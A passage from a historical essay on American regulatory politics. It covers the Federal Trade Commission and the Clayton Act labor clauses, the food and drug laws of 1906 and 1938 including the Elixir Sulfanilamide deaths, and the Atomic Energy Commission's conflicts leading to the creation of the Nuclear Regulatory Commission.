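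Friedman objects that her tables rarely separate region from party. The 1909 tariff vote divided members by region, with 80 percent of core members and 33 percent of periphery members in favor, but it divided them more sharply by party, with 99 percent of Republicans voting one way and 98 percent of Democrats the other. He also doubts that Southern sharecropping districts belong in the same group as Minnesota dairy towns. These objections make it hard to tell whether a Georgia Democrat in 1914 was voting to help the farmers he represented or to support his president.

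Party competition may explain the strong commission better than either of them. Wilson won in 1912 with 42 percent of the vote because Roosevelt split the Republicans. On May 30, 1914, Roosevelt opened the midterm campaign by attacking Wilson's policy toward the trusts. *Building a Democratic Majority* (James 2008) connects the FTC to the Democrats' need for Progressive voters. The timing fits, since Wilson accepted Rublee's plan within days of Roosevelt's attack. *Joseph E. Davies* (MacLean 2010) gives Davies a large role and describes demands from a wide range of interest groups, which is hard to reconcile with a single industry-led campaign.

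The Clayton Act therefore fits Sanders's account better, while the commission is closer to Kolko's. Kolko writes that the farm-state radicals influenced only "a clause or amendment, here and there". That may be fair for the commission, but the Clayton Act's labor clauses and ban on shared directors were such amendments, and no large firm had asked for them.

### The commission's weak start

Wilson's first appointees included Davies as chairman, Rublee, Edward Hurley, who was president of the Illinois Manufacturers' Association, and a Georgia businessman. In April 1915 United Cigar Stores asked them what they thought of a planned purchase. They had no clear authority to answer, but Arthur Eddy, a lawyer who promoted trade associations, pointed out that Congress had told them to "prevent" unfair methods, and argued that this must include warning a company beforehand. The commissioners agreed,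 and issued 48 advance rulings in the first year.

Business had now obtained from the commissioners what Congress had refused to put in the law. In 1916 Hurley told a group of employers, "I try to work wholly in the interest of business." He also had the commission print 350,000 bookkeeping guides, which small firms liked.

The commission was not always so friendly. During the First World War it investigated the five largest meatpackers and recommended that the government take over their stockyards. The packers and their allies in Congress fought back, and in 1921 Congress put the Department of Agriculture in charge of supervising meatpacking. In 1920 the Supreme Court had weakened section 5 in a case about dealers who refused to sell steel ties for cotton bales unless the buyer also took their bagging. Farm-state members had this kind of complaint in mind in 1914. The justices set aside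 the commission's order and held that courts would decide what "unfair methods of competition" meant.

In 1925 President Coolidge appointed William Humphrey, a former congressman who had worked for the lumber industry and thought the commission had been persecuting business. Under the new majority, the commission settled more complaints in private. Senator George Norris, the Nebraska Republican, accused the commission's enemies of destroying it from inside. Hofstadter, in *What Happened to the Antitrust Movement?*, summarized historians' usual account of the 1920s, in which the commission became "an agency controlled by business". Kovacic and Winerman, who worked at the commission when they wrote about its first decade, put more weight on how hard it was to build a new kind of institution and apply untried powers. Both explanations can be right, since the courts had narrowed section 5 before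 Humphrey arrived, but the new majority chose to settle more cases in private.

By the test of use, the commission was failing in the late 1920s, and it survived partly because it bothered no one powerful. Franklin Roosevelt fired Humphrey in 1933. Humphrey's estate sued for his salary, and the Supreme Court upheld commissioners' protection from being fired at will, which lasted until 2026. Like the railroad commission, the commission also found new supporters. Small merchants who were losing business to chain stores urged Congress to give it a stricter law on price discrimination, and Congress did so in 1936.

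### Duplex and the labor clauses

Federal judges, rather than a commission, would interpret sections 6 and 20, the unions' part of the bargain. The unions had been complaining about those judges' orders.

The test came from the printing industry, where four companies made newspaper presses. The machinists' union had persuaded three of them to accept an eight-hour day and a minimum wage scale. The fourth, the Duplex company of Battle Creek, Michigan, mostly worked a ten-hour day and refused to deal with the union. Two of the others then warned the union that they would end their agreements unless Duplex accepted the same terms. In August 1913 the union called a strike at Duplex, but only 14 of the factory's about 200 workers walked out. So machinists in New York tried to stop Duplex's presses from being used there. They warned customers not to buy them, told a trucking company not to haul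 them and threatened an exhibition with a strike if it displayed one.

The lower courts sided with the union, but six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Duplex Printing Press Company v. Deering* (1921). The majority held that section 6 protected a union's existence and its "normal" activities but not a conspiracy in restraint of trade, and that section 20 covered only people "proximately and substantially concerned" in a dispute about their own jobs. The New York machinists did not work for Duplex, so section 20 did not cover them. Justice Mahlon Pitney wrote for the majority that "Congress had in mind particular industrial controversies, not a general class war." He also relied on Webb's answer to Volstead.

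Brandeis, whom Wilson had put on the Court in 1916, dissented with two colleagues. He argued that the New York machinists had their own interest in the dispute, because if Duplex could keep its longer hours, its competitors would have to follow. By refusing to install the presses, the union was defending its members' working conditions everywhere. He also thought that Congress, not judges, should decide which tactics were fair, and that it had done so in 1914.

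The majority had the stronger argument about what Congress intended on the secondary boycott, since Webb had been so clear. Its reading of "employer and employees" was much weaker. Under that reading, section 20 gave almost no help to a national union, because most of the union's members would be outsiders to any dispute at one factory.

The Clayton Act of 1914, which Gompers had celebrated, also weakened the unions' legal position. Before then, a company could sue for damages under the Sherman Act, but only the government could obtain an injunction under it. Section 16 of the Clayton Act let private parties ask for one. Congress meant this to help small firms against monopolies, but Duplex used it to get an injunction against the machinists.

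Farmers had relied on section 6 too, but it did not cover cooperatives that issued shares. They still had plenty of votes in Congress, which in 1922 passed the Capper-Volstead Act, explicitly allowing farmers to market their crops together whether or not their cooperatives issued shares. The unions had to wait until 1932 for the Norris-La Guardia Act, which barred federal courts from issuing injunctions in most labor disputes. Its Senate sponsor was George Norris of Nebraska, Bryan's state. Its drafters had learned from *Duplex*, and they defined labor disputes to include those between people who did not stand "in the proximate relation of employer and employee".

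## Food and drug regulation, 1906 to 1938

No government office had the job of defending the Clayton Act's labor clauses, so the unions had to argue for them before judges who disliked boycotts. Supporters of a federal food law had an ally in government, the chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture, who campaigned with them for about twenty years. When Congress passed the law in 1906, his bureau got the job of enforcing it.

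### Butter, whiskey and patent medicines

By the 1880s many Americans lived in cities and ate food that strangers had processed in another state. Young's *The Long Struggle for the Law* lists the ingredients of one "strawberry jam": apple scraps, glucose, coal-tar dye and timothy seeds. Makers of real jam could not match the price, and businesses like theirs pushed for the first broad food bills in Congress. One bill grew out of a competition for which a wholesale grocer provided the prize money. An English food analyst won by adapting a British law.

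Some producers also wanted to hurt honest competitors. Margarine was a cheap substitute for butter that working-class families liked. In 1886 dairy farmers got Congress to tax it at 2 cents a pound and to charge every shop that sold it $48 a year. For a grocer who sold 20 pounds a week, the fee came to nearly 5 cents a pound on top of the tax. Federal restrictions on margarine lasted until 1950.

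*The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) describes similar fights over other products. Distillers of straight whiskey, mostly in Kentucky, Maryland, Virginia and Pennsylvania, were losing customers to cheaper blends from Illinois, Indiana and Ohio. They wanted a law requiring blenders to state the contents on the label. Companies that made baking powder with cream of tartar wanted a law that would handicap the cheaper kind, made with alum.

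Other groups had their own grievances. Women's clubs worried about what their members were feeding their families. The Women's Christian Temperance Union objected to the alcohol in patent medicines, the secret-formula remedies that anyone could buy without seeing a doctor. These remedies took business from members of the American Medical Association, which also thought them dangerous. Chemists who enforced state food laws could do nothing about goods that arrived from another state in an unopened package. Large manufacturers and wholesalers were tired of following a different law in every state. One jam maker complained that "we have to manufacture differently for each state."

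The same quarrels that brought producers to Washington also blocked the bills. Corn and hog farmers wanted a law because rivals were mixing cottonseed oil into lard. The Senate passed their bill in 1892, but cottonseed producers stopped it in the House. By 1900 no wording could satisfy the makers of both kinds of baking powder. Patent medicine companies opposed any bill that covered their products, and so did many newspapers that depended on their advertising. Southern conservatives objected on constitutional grounds, and a Georgia congressman said the federal government "was not created for the purpose of cutting your toe nails or corns." Some state officials feared that federal inspectors would replace them.

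### Harvey Wiley's campaign

Harvey Wiley, a chemist and physician from Indiana, became the department's chief chemist in 1883. His office, later called the Bureau of Chemistry, began publishing studies of adulterated food in 1887. At first he regarded most adulteration as harmless fraud, but he came to think some of it was dangerous. Between 1898 and 1900 he helped organize three national congresses where rival interests, including brewers, beekeepers, druggists, temperance women and state officials, tried to agree on a bill. They made progress, but not on margarine, whiskey or baking powder.

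Wiley also sought public support. From 1902 he fed chemical preservatives to volunteers from the department's staff to see whether they became ill, and reporters called them the Poison Squad. He spoke regularly to women's clubs. He helped Samuel Hopkins Adams gather material for his attack on patent medicines in *Collier's* magazine in the fall of 1905. The bureau also supplied chemical analyses to groups that wanted more evidence.

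Law and Libecap tried to measure what the articles changed by comparing two Senate votes, one in March 1903 on whether to take up a food and drug bill and one in February 1906 on the bill that became law. In 1903, senators from states that made a lot of patent medicine or blended whiskey were less likely to vote yes, and the strength of a state's temperance union made no clear difference. In 1906, the medicine and blended whiskey effects were no longer detectable, and senators from states with a strong temperance union were much more likely to vote yes. Senators from straight whiskey states favored the bill both times.

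This fits the idea that the articles made it politically risky to side with the medicine companies. But the first vote was procedural, and the Senate passed the 1906 bill by 63 to 4, so the second result mostly compares senators who voted yes with those who did not vote. President Theodore Roosevelt had also asked Congress for a food law in December 1905, between the two votes.

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which described filthy Chicago meatpacking plants, mattered more in the House. Meat sales fell by half in the uproar that followed. The House leadership was letting the Senate's food bill die until Roosevelt insisted that the Speaker bring it to the floor. He signed the Pure Food and Drug Act on June 30, 1906, along with a separate meat inspection law.

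The Act banned adulterated and mislabeled food and drugs from interstate trade. Medicine makers had to state how much alcohol and how much of certain narcotics their products contained. Wiley's chemists would look for violations and prepare cases for judges and juries to decide. In *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, a speech on the law that later replaced the Act, Junod (2018) says Wiley expected to need few prosecutions because his chemists would explain problems to companies, which would then fix them.

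### Carpenter's argument about reputation

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter uses Wiley as one of his main examples of bureaucratic autonomy. By this he means that officials do what they think best, and politicians let them even though they would have preferred something else. Carpenter counts more than a hundred organizations behind the 1906 bill and credits Wiley and his colleagues with writing it, over the opposition of the Speaker of the House.

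He thinks an agency needs two things to get there. The first is a reputation, based on real ability, for doing something useful that no other body can do. The second is ties to many different kinds of supporters, so that no single party, region or industry can turn everyone against it. The Interior Department had neither, although it gave out billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans in every state. The Agriculture Department had chemists whom farmers, doctors and clubwomen all trusted, and after 1906 those groups helped it resist attempts to narrow its work.

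Kolko traces an agency's power to the firms it regulates, while Carpenter argues that officials earn that power and can use it against the firms. Carpenter agrees with Skowronek that the government gained new abilities before the New Deal. But Skowronek gives the independent commissions a central place, and Carpenter thinks the old executive departments mattered far more. He points out that the railroad commission took nine years to produce the merger plan Congress ordered in 1920. He also doubts that replacing party workers with professional civil servants was enough, since organized interests could still influence who ran an agency. Sanders explains laws by the regions that voted for them. Carpenter objects that a vote cannot settle what an agency will do ten years later, so historians must also study the agency's own records.

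Of the four accounts, this one best explains why the food law had a defender after 1906. But a good reputation is easiest to see in agencies that succeeded, and it can be hard to tell whether the reputation or the success came first. Wiley's independence is also in dispute. In *The Politics of Purity*, Coppin and High argue that he was secretly allied with firms that stood to gain from the law, and that he used the law to build up his bureau. He did enforce it in ways that favored straight whiskey and foods without preservatives.

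But the favored firms did not keep their advantage. Straight whiskey distillers had helped to pass the law but had no control over the people who enforced it. Under Roosevelt, the government ruled that much of what blenders sold could not be labeled simply "whiskey." President Taft reversed this in 1909 and let blenders use the name as long as the label described the product. Wiley resigned a few years after the Act passed, and Law and Libecap found that his successors were mostly professional officials without close ties to industry.

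### The 1911 ruling on false cures

A bigger setback came in 1911, when the Supreme Court ruled in favor of a Kansas City man named Johnson, whom the government had prosecuted for selling a worthless cancer treatment. The Court held that the Act covered false statements about what a medicine contained, but not false claims about what it could cure.

Congress responded the next year with the Sherley Amendment, which made a curative claim illegal if it was "false and fraudulent". The word "fraudulent" meant that the government had to prove the seller knew the claim was untrue. For example, a jury acquitted the maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed for diabetics. Banbar was not poisonous, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die.

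The groups that had been angriest about patent medicines got little help with them. Law and Libecap conclude that the bureau never successfully regulated the patent medicine industry, the problem that had caught the public's attention in 1905. The bureau did better with food manufacturers, partly by giving them technical advice and certifying their products. Its regulatory part became a separate agency in 1927 and took the name Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1930.

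### Five years in Congress

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, got President Franklin Roosevelt's permission to replace the 1906 Act. FDA officials and a few outside lawyers drafted the bill. Cavers, one of the lawyers, wrote a detailed account of what followed, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, in which he admits to being a biased judge. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the bill in June 1933 without having read all of it.

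The FDA could not legally spend money on lobbying, so it put together an exhibition of products it had no power to take off the market. The exhibition, which a reporter called the Chamber of Horrors, included an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users, and Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy.

Almost every congressional district had a business that the bill would affect. The opponents tried to weaken the bill clause by clause. They did not expect to prevent a new law altogether, and Cavers thinks they feared that an outright victory would make customers suspicious.

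Patent medicine companies fought the FDA's practice of seizing a product in many places at once, which forced the maker to defend a lawsuit in each. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to limit the agency to a single seizure in most cases of mislabeling. Publishers opposed official quality grades for food because the grades might make brand advertising less valuable, and Copeland dropped them in 1934. Apple growers had been furious with Tugwell since 1933, when he cut the amount of lead-based insecticide they could leave on fruit. They wanted judges to be able to overrule the department's scientists on how much poison was safe.

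The FDA's most damaging opponent was another regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, which already had power over false advertising and did not want to share it. Drug companies preferred the commission because it could only order an advertiser to stop and could not penalize a first offense. The commissioners, several of them former House members, lobbied Congress hard. In June 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against giving the FDA power over health-related advertising, which killed the bill for that Congress. This fits poorly with Carpenter's theory, because the agency with the scientific reputation lost to the one with friends in the House.

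The bill's supporters were also divided. Consumers' Research, a group that tested products and published the results, dismissed the revised bill of 1934 as "emasculated" and demanded that Copeland step aside because he gave health talks on a radio program that advertised yeast. Liberals who listened to the group lost interest in the bill. The women's organizations were disappointed by many of the same changes, but they worked harder. In 1937 fourteen of them prepared a detailed criticism of the weakened version, which Copeland put into the record. Thirty years after the first law, women's groups were still the most active public supporters of a strong law.

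### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective drug for streptococcal infections, sold as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that Southern customers wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, which is used in antifreeze. The laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and smell, but not for safety, which the law did not require. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981) notes that medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

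The company shipped 240 gallons in September. In October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. The FDA sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the rest of the shipment. They went through thousands of sales slips and traced patients whom doctors had recorded only with entries such as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". In South Carolina an inspector found a bottle on a dead man's grave, where his family had left it according to custom. The agency recovered all but about six gallons.

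The elixir killed 105 people, 34 of them children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Early counts were lower, and Cavers gave a range from 73 to over 90. The FDA could seize the elixir because its label was false. An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one didn't. If Massengill had called it a solution, the FDA could not have seized it.

Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, made this point publicly and asked for a law that would let companies sell only medicines that were safe when used as directed. Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs within weeks. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938, and the House put a similar section into the main bill. Congress passed the final bill on June 13. Copeland died four days later, and Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25.

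| Situation | Before the 1938 Act | After it |
|---|---|---|
| A label promises a false cure | The government had to prove intent to deceive | The government had to prove only that the label was false or misleading |
| A drug is dangerous when taken as directed | Legal, if it was as strong as the label said and the label was truthful | Illegal |
| A company wants to sell a new drug | It could start at once | It had to submit evidence of safety first |
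| A drug advertisement is false | The Federal Trade Commission could order the advertiser to stop | The commission kept this power, with stronger penalties under a separate 1938 law |
| A cosmetic or medical device is harmful | The FDA had no authority over it | The FDA could act against it |

The application for a new drug had to include full reports of safety tests, the drug's ingredients and exact composition, a description of how the company made it, samples if the government asked for them, and the proposed label. If the government did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling. Officials could extend the wait to 180 days and could refuse the drug if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that it was safe. A company did not have to show that the drug worked.

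### What the deaths changed

Some scholars think regulation generally follows a scandal or disaster that turns the public against an industry. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, a 2007 article on the 1938 Act, presents this as the main alternative to the theory that industries write their own rules. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, says the outcry over Elixir Sulfanilamide reshaped the drug provisions and pushed the whole bill through Congress.

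The second half of that claim is doubtful. The Senate had already passed versions of the bill in 1935 and 1937, and the House had passed one in 1936. Cavers thought throughout that some law would pass, and he directly credits the deaths only with the new-drug section. The deaths may well have hurried the House, which had done nothing with the bill in 1937. But they did not make Congress generally tougher on industry. In March 1938, five months after the deaths, Congress left drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission. In June the House voted for a version of the apple growers' clause that would have let any one of more than eighty district courts block a regulation nationwide. Negotiators from the two chambers softened the clause only at the end.

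The new-drug section is different because the disaster deserves most of the credit for it. The drafters of 1933 had to revise the law without changing the basic way the FDA worked, and Cavers later judged that a more ambitious plan, such as licensing, could not have passed. Even their original bill would probably not have prevented the deaths, since it would have let the FDA seize a dangerous drug only after it was on sale. In 1938 the Senate accepted advance review without an argument, and nothing that women's clubs or FDA officials had done comes close to explaining that change.

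Changing the law still took people who were ready to use the elixir disaster. Other products, including a drug called dinitrophenol, had killed or blinded people in the 1930s without prompting Congress to act. The elixir killed more than a hundred people in a few weeks, and all the deaths could be traced to one missing test. The FDA could say exactly what power it had lacked, and members of Congress could add that power to a pending bill. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later history of the agency, stresses how skillfully FDA officials exploited such opportunities.

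The new section changed the FDA's position more than anything else in the Act. Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, points out that most regulators can act only once a product is on the market, while the FDA can keep a drug off the market. After 1938, a company had to persuade the agency before it could sell a new drug.

In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the firm was still waiting when doctors abroad found that the drug caused severe birth defects. The firm's parent company was the former Vick Chemical, which had been prominent in the patent medicine makers' campaign against multiple seizures. Congress had another drug bill pending at the time. It passed in 1962 and required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

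## Nuclear power: scientists, local opponents and divided unions in the 1970s

The chemists who enforced the food law had no duty to help companies sell food. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to build up an industry and also protect the public from it. Congress created the AEC in 1946, when atomic energy mostly meant weapons, and opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. From then on the commission promoted nuclear plants, licensed them and policed their safety. As the NRC's *History* explains, the AEC wanted to keep the public safe without rules so strict that they would hold back the industry. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. Its historians are the main source for this story, and they are harder on the old agency than on their own.)

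In 1969 the AEC had $239 million for developing and regulating civilian reactors, and only $9 million of it went to regulation. Utilities had ordered four plants in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new reactors were several times larger than any that had run commercially. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent.

### Residents, environmentalists and dissenting scientists

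Local protests helped to stop two planned plants in 1963 and 1964, one in the middle of New York City and the other at Bodega Bay, California, near the San Andreas fault. Neighbors could also oppose a plant through the licensing process. A utility needed one license to build a plant and another to operate it, and people who lived nearby could join the hearings as "intervenors", who could question witnesses and challenge the evidence.

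Many environmentalists at first favored nuclear power because coal plants polluted the air. They changed their minds because nuclear plants put more waste heat into rivers and lakes than coal plants did, which could harm fish. The AEC said it had authority only over radiation, and the courts agreed. The agency also opposed bills to widen its authority unless coal plants had to meet the same rules, because cooling towers would make nuclear power less competitive. Congress eventually passed a law that covered most coal plants too. By then many utilities were building cooling towers anyway, because lawsuits and delays cost more. According to the NRC's short history of nuclear regulation, this dispute turned wary environmentalists into open opponents.

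Some of the most damaging critics worked for the AEC. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory the commission funded, calculated that 17,000 more Americans would get cancer each year if everyone received the average radiation dose that the rules allowed, 0.17 rem a year. In a country of about 200 million, they were assuming one extra cancer for every 2,000 rem received across the population. Later official estimates of the risk were in the same range. But the AEC was right that its plants could not expose the whole country to the limit. Most released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity the rules allowed in liquids and less than 1 percent in gases.

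In 1971 the AEC proposed design targets that would cut permitted releases about a hundredfold. Industry protested, although many plants were already close to the new level. Gofman and Tamplin had first asked for a tenfold cut and then for zero releases.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to oppose the misuse of technology, took up the issue of reactor accidents. Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Daniel Ford led this work. They argued mostly about pipes, pumps and temperatures, so the AEC's engineers could not easily dismiss their arguments as scaremongering.

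### Unions on both sides

The construction unions wanted the plants, as many of them want data centers today. A large plant employed thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other workers for years. In 1976, labor organizations helped utilities defeat Proposition 15, a California ballot measure to restrict nuclear power, by about two to one. Two years later, the construction unions signed a national agreement with the largest nuclear contractors that banned strikes at plant sites.

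Other unions had different interests. The United Auto Workers and two other unions went to court in 1956 to stop a reactor near Detroit, where many of their members lived. They lost in the Supreme Court in 1961, and the reactor suffered a partial fuel melt five years later. The coal miners' union disliked government support for a competitor to coal. The Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers represented people who handled nuclear materials and complained about safety inside the plants. Karen Silkwood, an activist in that union at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, died in a car crash in November 1974 on her way to meet a reporter and a union official.

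Labor had no common position to bring to Congress, because construction workers stood to lose their jobs if a plant was canceled, while an autoworker who lived beside it gained little from its construction.

### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The opponents won their biggest legal victory in a case about a plant on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, where Baltimore Gas and Electric was building two reactors. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC read the Act narrowly. It planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss environmental issues at a hearing only if somebody raised them, and it put off applying the Act in licensing cases until March 1971.

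Local environmentalists and their allies sued, and on July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for them in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the National Environmental Policy Act "makes a mockery of the Act". The commission had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental costs and consider alternatives even if nobody objected, and could not "sit back, like an umpire". Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) noted that the ruling put every other federal agency on notice.

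James Schlesinger, the AEC's new chairman, decided not to appeal. That October he told industry groups not to expect the commission "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* reports that the AEC stopped licensing plants for eighteen months while it rewrote its rules.

But the court had only ordered the AEC to study the plant's effects. The commission did so, and Calvert Cliffs began producing power in 1975. In 1998 its owner became the first in the country to ask to run a nuclear plant beyond its original forty-year license.

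### The emergency-cooling hearings

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless an emergency system pumps in more water. Engineers had counted on the containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, to hold the radioactivity if that system failed. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that in the new, larger reactors the molten fuel might break through the containment. Public safety now depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested at full size.

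In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor. They heated a simulated core nine inches long, about a sixteenth of the real length, let the water escape through a break and injected the emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of the new water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result didn't prove that real systems would fail, but it cast doubt on the calculations behind them.

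The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim standards, which forced some plants to run at lower power. When news of the tests got out, the Union of Concerned Scientists called the standards "operationally vague and meaningless". Some scientists in the AEC's laboratories shared the group's doubts.

The commission then held public hearings on a single rule for all plants, partly to avoid reopening the subject in every licensing case. The hearings began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. Sixty citizens' groups from around the country joined as one party, with the Union of Concerned Scientists as its technical arm, according to Ford and Kendall (1974). The four American reactor manufacturers and a group of utilities were on the other side. The transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages, and the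 testimony made public how much the AEC's own experts disagreed.

Critics also tried to get plants closed in the meantime. Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) describes an unsuccessful suit by Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth against the licensing of twenty plants under the interim standards. The hearings hurt the AEC's reputation more than they changed its engineering standards. The commission's final rule, issued in December 1973, lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal tubes around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and tightened some of the calculations. The NRC's historians call these changes small but important.

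### Who split the commission in 1974

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 ended the AEC's double task of promoting and regulating nuclear power, which critics had attacked for years as a conflict of interest. But the energy crisis influenced the timing of the Act more than the critics did.

Early in 1971 President Richard Nixon proposed a large department of natural resources that would have left the AEC mostly intact. The cooling tests and the Calvert Cliffs ruling did not change that plan immediately. In June 1973 he proposed combining the AEC's laboratories with other energy research in a new agency, which would leave the licensing staff as a separate commission. Arab countries cut off oil to the United States that October, and in November Nixon asked Congress to pass this part of his plan at once. A House committee held three days of hearings and approved it 40 to 0 on December 5.

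The House committee did mention growing criticism of the AEC's double role. It also complained that a nuclear plant could take ten years to start running, and wanted that time cut without sacrificing safety. Electric utilities endorsed the bill, and its sponsors included two leaders of the congressional committee that had long supported the AEC. Their version kept the AEC's members and only changed its name, to the Nuclear Energy Commission.

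Critics had more influence in the Senate. Ford and representatives of three environmental groups testified there in December 1973, and the senators later called the AEC's chairman back to answer the critics' concerns. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the committee's amendments drew on suggestions from both sides.

| Subject | Administration's bill | Senate committee's version |
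|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | AEC members would carry on without a new Senate vote | The Senate would have to confirm every member |
| Safety research | The new energy research agency would help to set priorities | The commission would have its own research office and staff |
| Defects in plants | No provision | Penalties for company officials and employees who failed to report them |
| Accidents and other abnormal events | No provision | The commission would have to inform the public within five days |
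| Citizens' groups in hearings | No provision | The commission would have to give them existing studies and consider requests for new ones |

The final Act, which President Gerald Ford signed in October 1974, kept the research office and the duty to report defects. The NRC would have five members with fixed terms, whom the president could remove only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Congress acted when it did because officials wanted more energy, which is probably also why the bill passed so easily. The critics gave Congress a reason to separate the regulator, and they helped make it stronger than a renamed AEC would have been. Neither committee listed a union among its witnesses.

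### Delay for the neighbors, rules for the scientists

Intervenors could make a hearing longer and more expensive, but they seldom won. In one licensing case in 1971, opponents raised 31 safety objections. The hearing board rejected 17 as irrelevant, too general or plainly without merit, and agreed to hear only one. Most of the rest challenged the AEC's general rules, which a board for a single plant could not simply set aside.

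Delay could still be enough to stop a plant. An Indiana utility applied in August 1970 to build one at Bailly, on the shore of Lake Michigan. It gave up in 1981 after years of lawsuits and rising costs. In New Hampshire, police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at the Seabrook site in 1977. The plant there opened in 1990, seventeen years after its owners applied to build it.

States had limited power to help local opponents. When Minnesota tried to hold a plant to about 3 percent of the radiation that the AEC allowed, federal courts ruled that only the federal government could set such limits. In 1976, California instead barred new plants until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1983, reasoning that a state could refuse a plant on economic grounds.

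The scientists and the neighbors helped each other up to 1973. The citizens' groups gave the scientists a national following, and their local licensing fights gave the AEC much of its reason to listen to the scientists and hold a national hearing on cooling. In return, the groups got arguments that had nothing to do with protecting their own view of the bay.

The result suited the scientists better than it suited the neighbors. Once the commission had a general rule on emergency cooling, a utility that met it could no longer lose a license over whether the rule was good enough. This took away one of the neighbors' best arguments, and the safety improvement made the plant easier to defend. The delays gave officials and utilities a reason to demand faster licensing. The scientists kept up the pressure after the Act passed. *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* (Gruss,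 1974) describes how, in November 1974, they and the Sierra Club jointly attacked an AEC study that had found the risk of a serious accident to be very low.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced it to a very low flow. About half the core melted. About 144,000 people left the area over five days. But the containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

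The accident supported the critics' claim that the industry and the commission were too confident. But the critics had argued mostly about whether the equipment would work after a large pipe broke, and in this accident it worked until operators turned it down. Both sides had given too little attention to small faults and to operators.

The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses until February 1980. It then required better training for operators, put at least two inspectors at every plant site and made utilities plan to evacuate everyone within ten miles. The evacuation rule gave opponents a new way to block a plant. New York State refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner agreed never to run it commercially. Massachusetts tried the same with Seabrook, just across its border. In 1988 the NRC decided it could accept a utility's own plan if a state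 refused to help, and Seabrook later got its license.

By then the critics' influence in Washington had declined. Wellock and Boyle (2025) record in *Atomic Fission* that the commission survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. It kept its powers and used them, sometimes against the wishes of the industry and sometimes against those of its critics. In 1990 it proposed to stop regulating some very weakly radioactive materials, but dropped the idea after a public outcry.

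### Did the commission stifle the industry?

In 1994 a consulting firm hired by the nuclear industry's main trade group called the NRC's practices a "serious threat to America's nuclear energy resource". The firm argued that the commission punished small failings, dictated methods instead of results and helped price nuclear power out of the market. The NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, partly agreed, saying the commission had been "a factor" in rising costs and should look for rules whose costs outweighed their safety benefits. In 1998 a senator who controlled the NRC's budget threatened deep cuts, and two years later the commission replaced the plant rating system that companies disliked most.

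The cost of building nuclear plants had soared. A small Massachusetts plant that opened in 1960 cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts of capacity, while Seabrook cost more than $6 billion for 1,150. Adjusted for inflation, Seabrook cost about five times as much per megawatt. Regulation was one cause of the increase, along with lawsuits, high interest rates and companies' own mistakes in building very large plants.

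Regulation is a weaker explanation for the lack of new orders. Utilities stopped ordering plants in 1978, before Three Mile Island, as growth in demand for electricity slowed. The NRC gave full-power licenses to more than forty reactors in the nine years after August 1980. Between 2012 and 2018 it approved fourteen new reactors. Utilities finished only two, both in Georgia, though strict rules may have made the other twelve more expensive.

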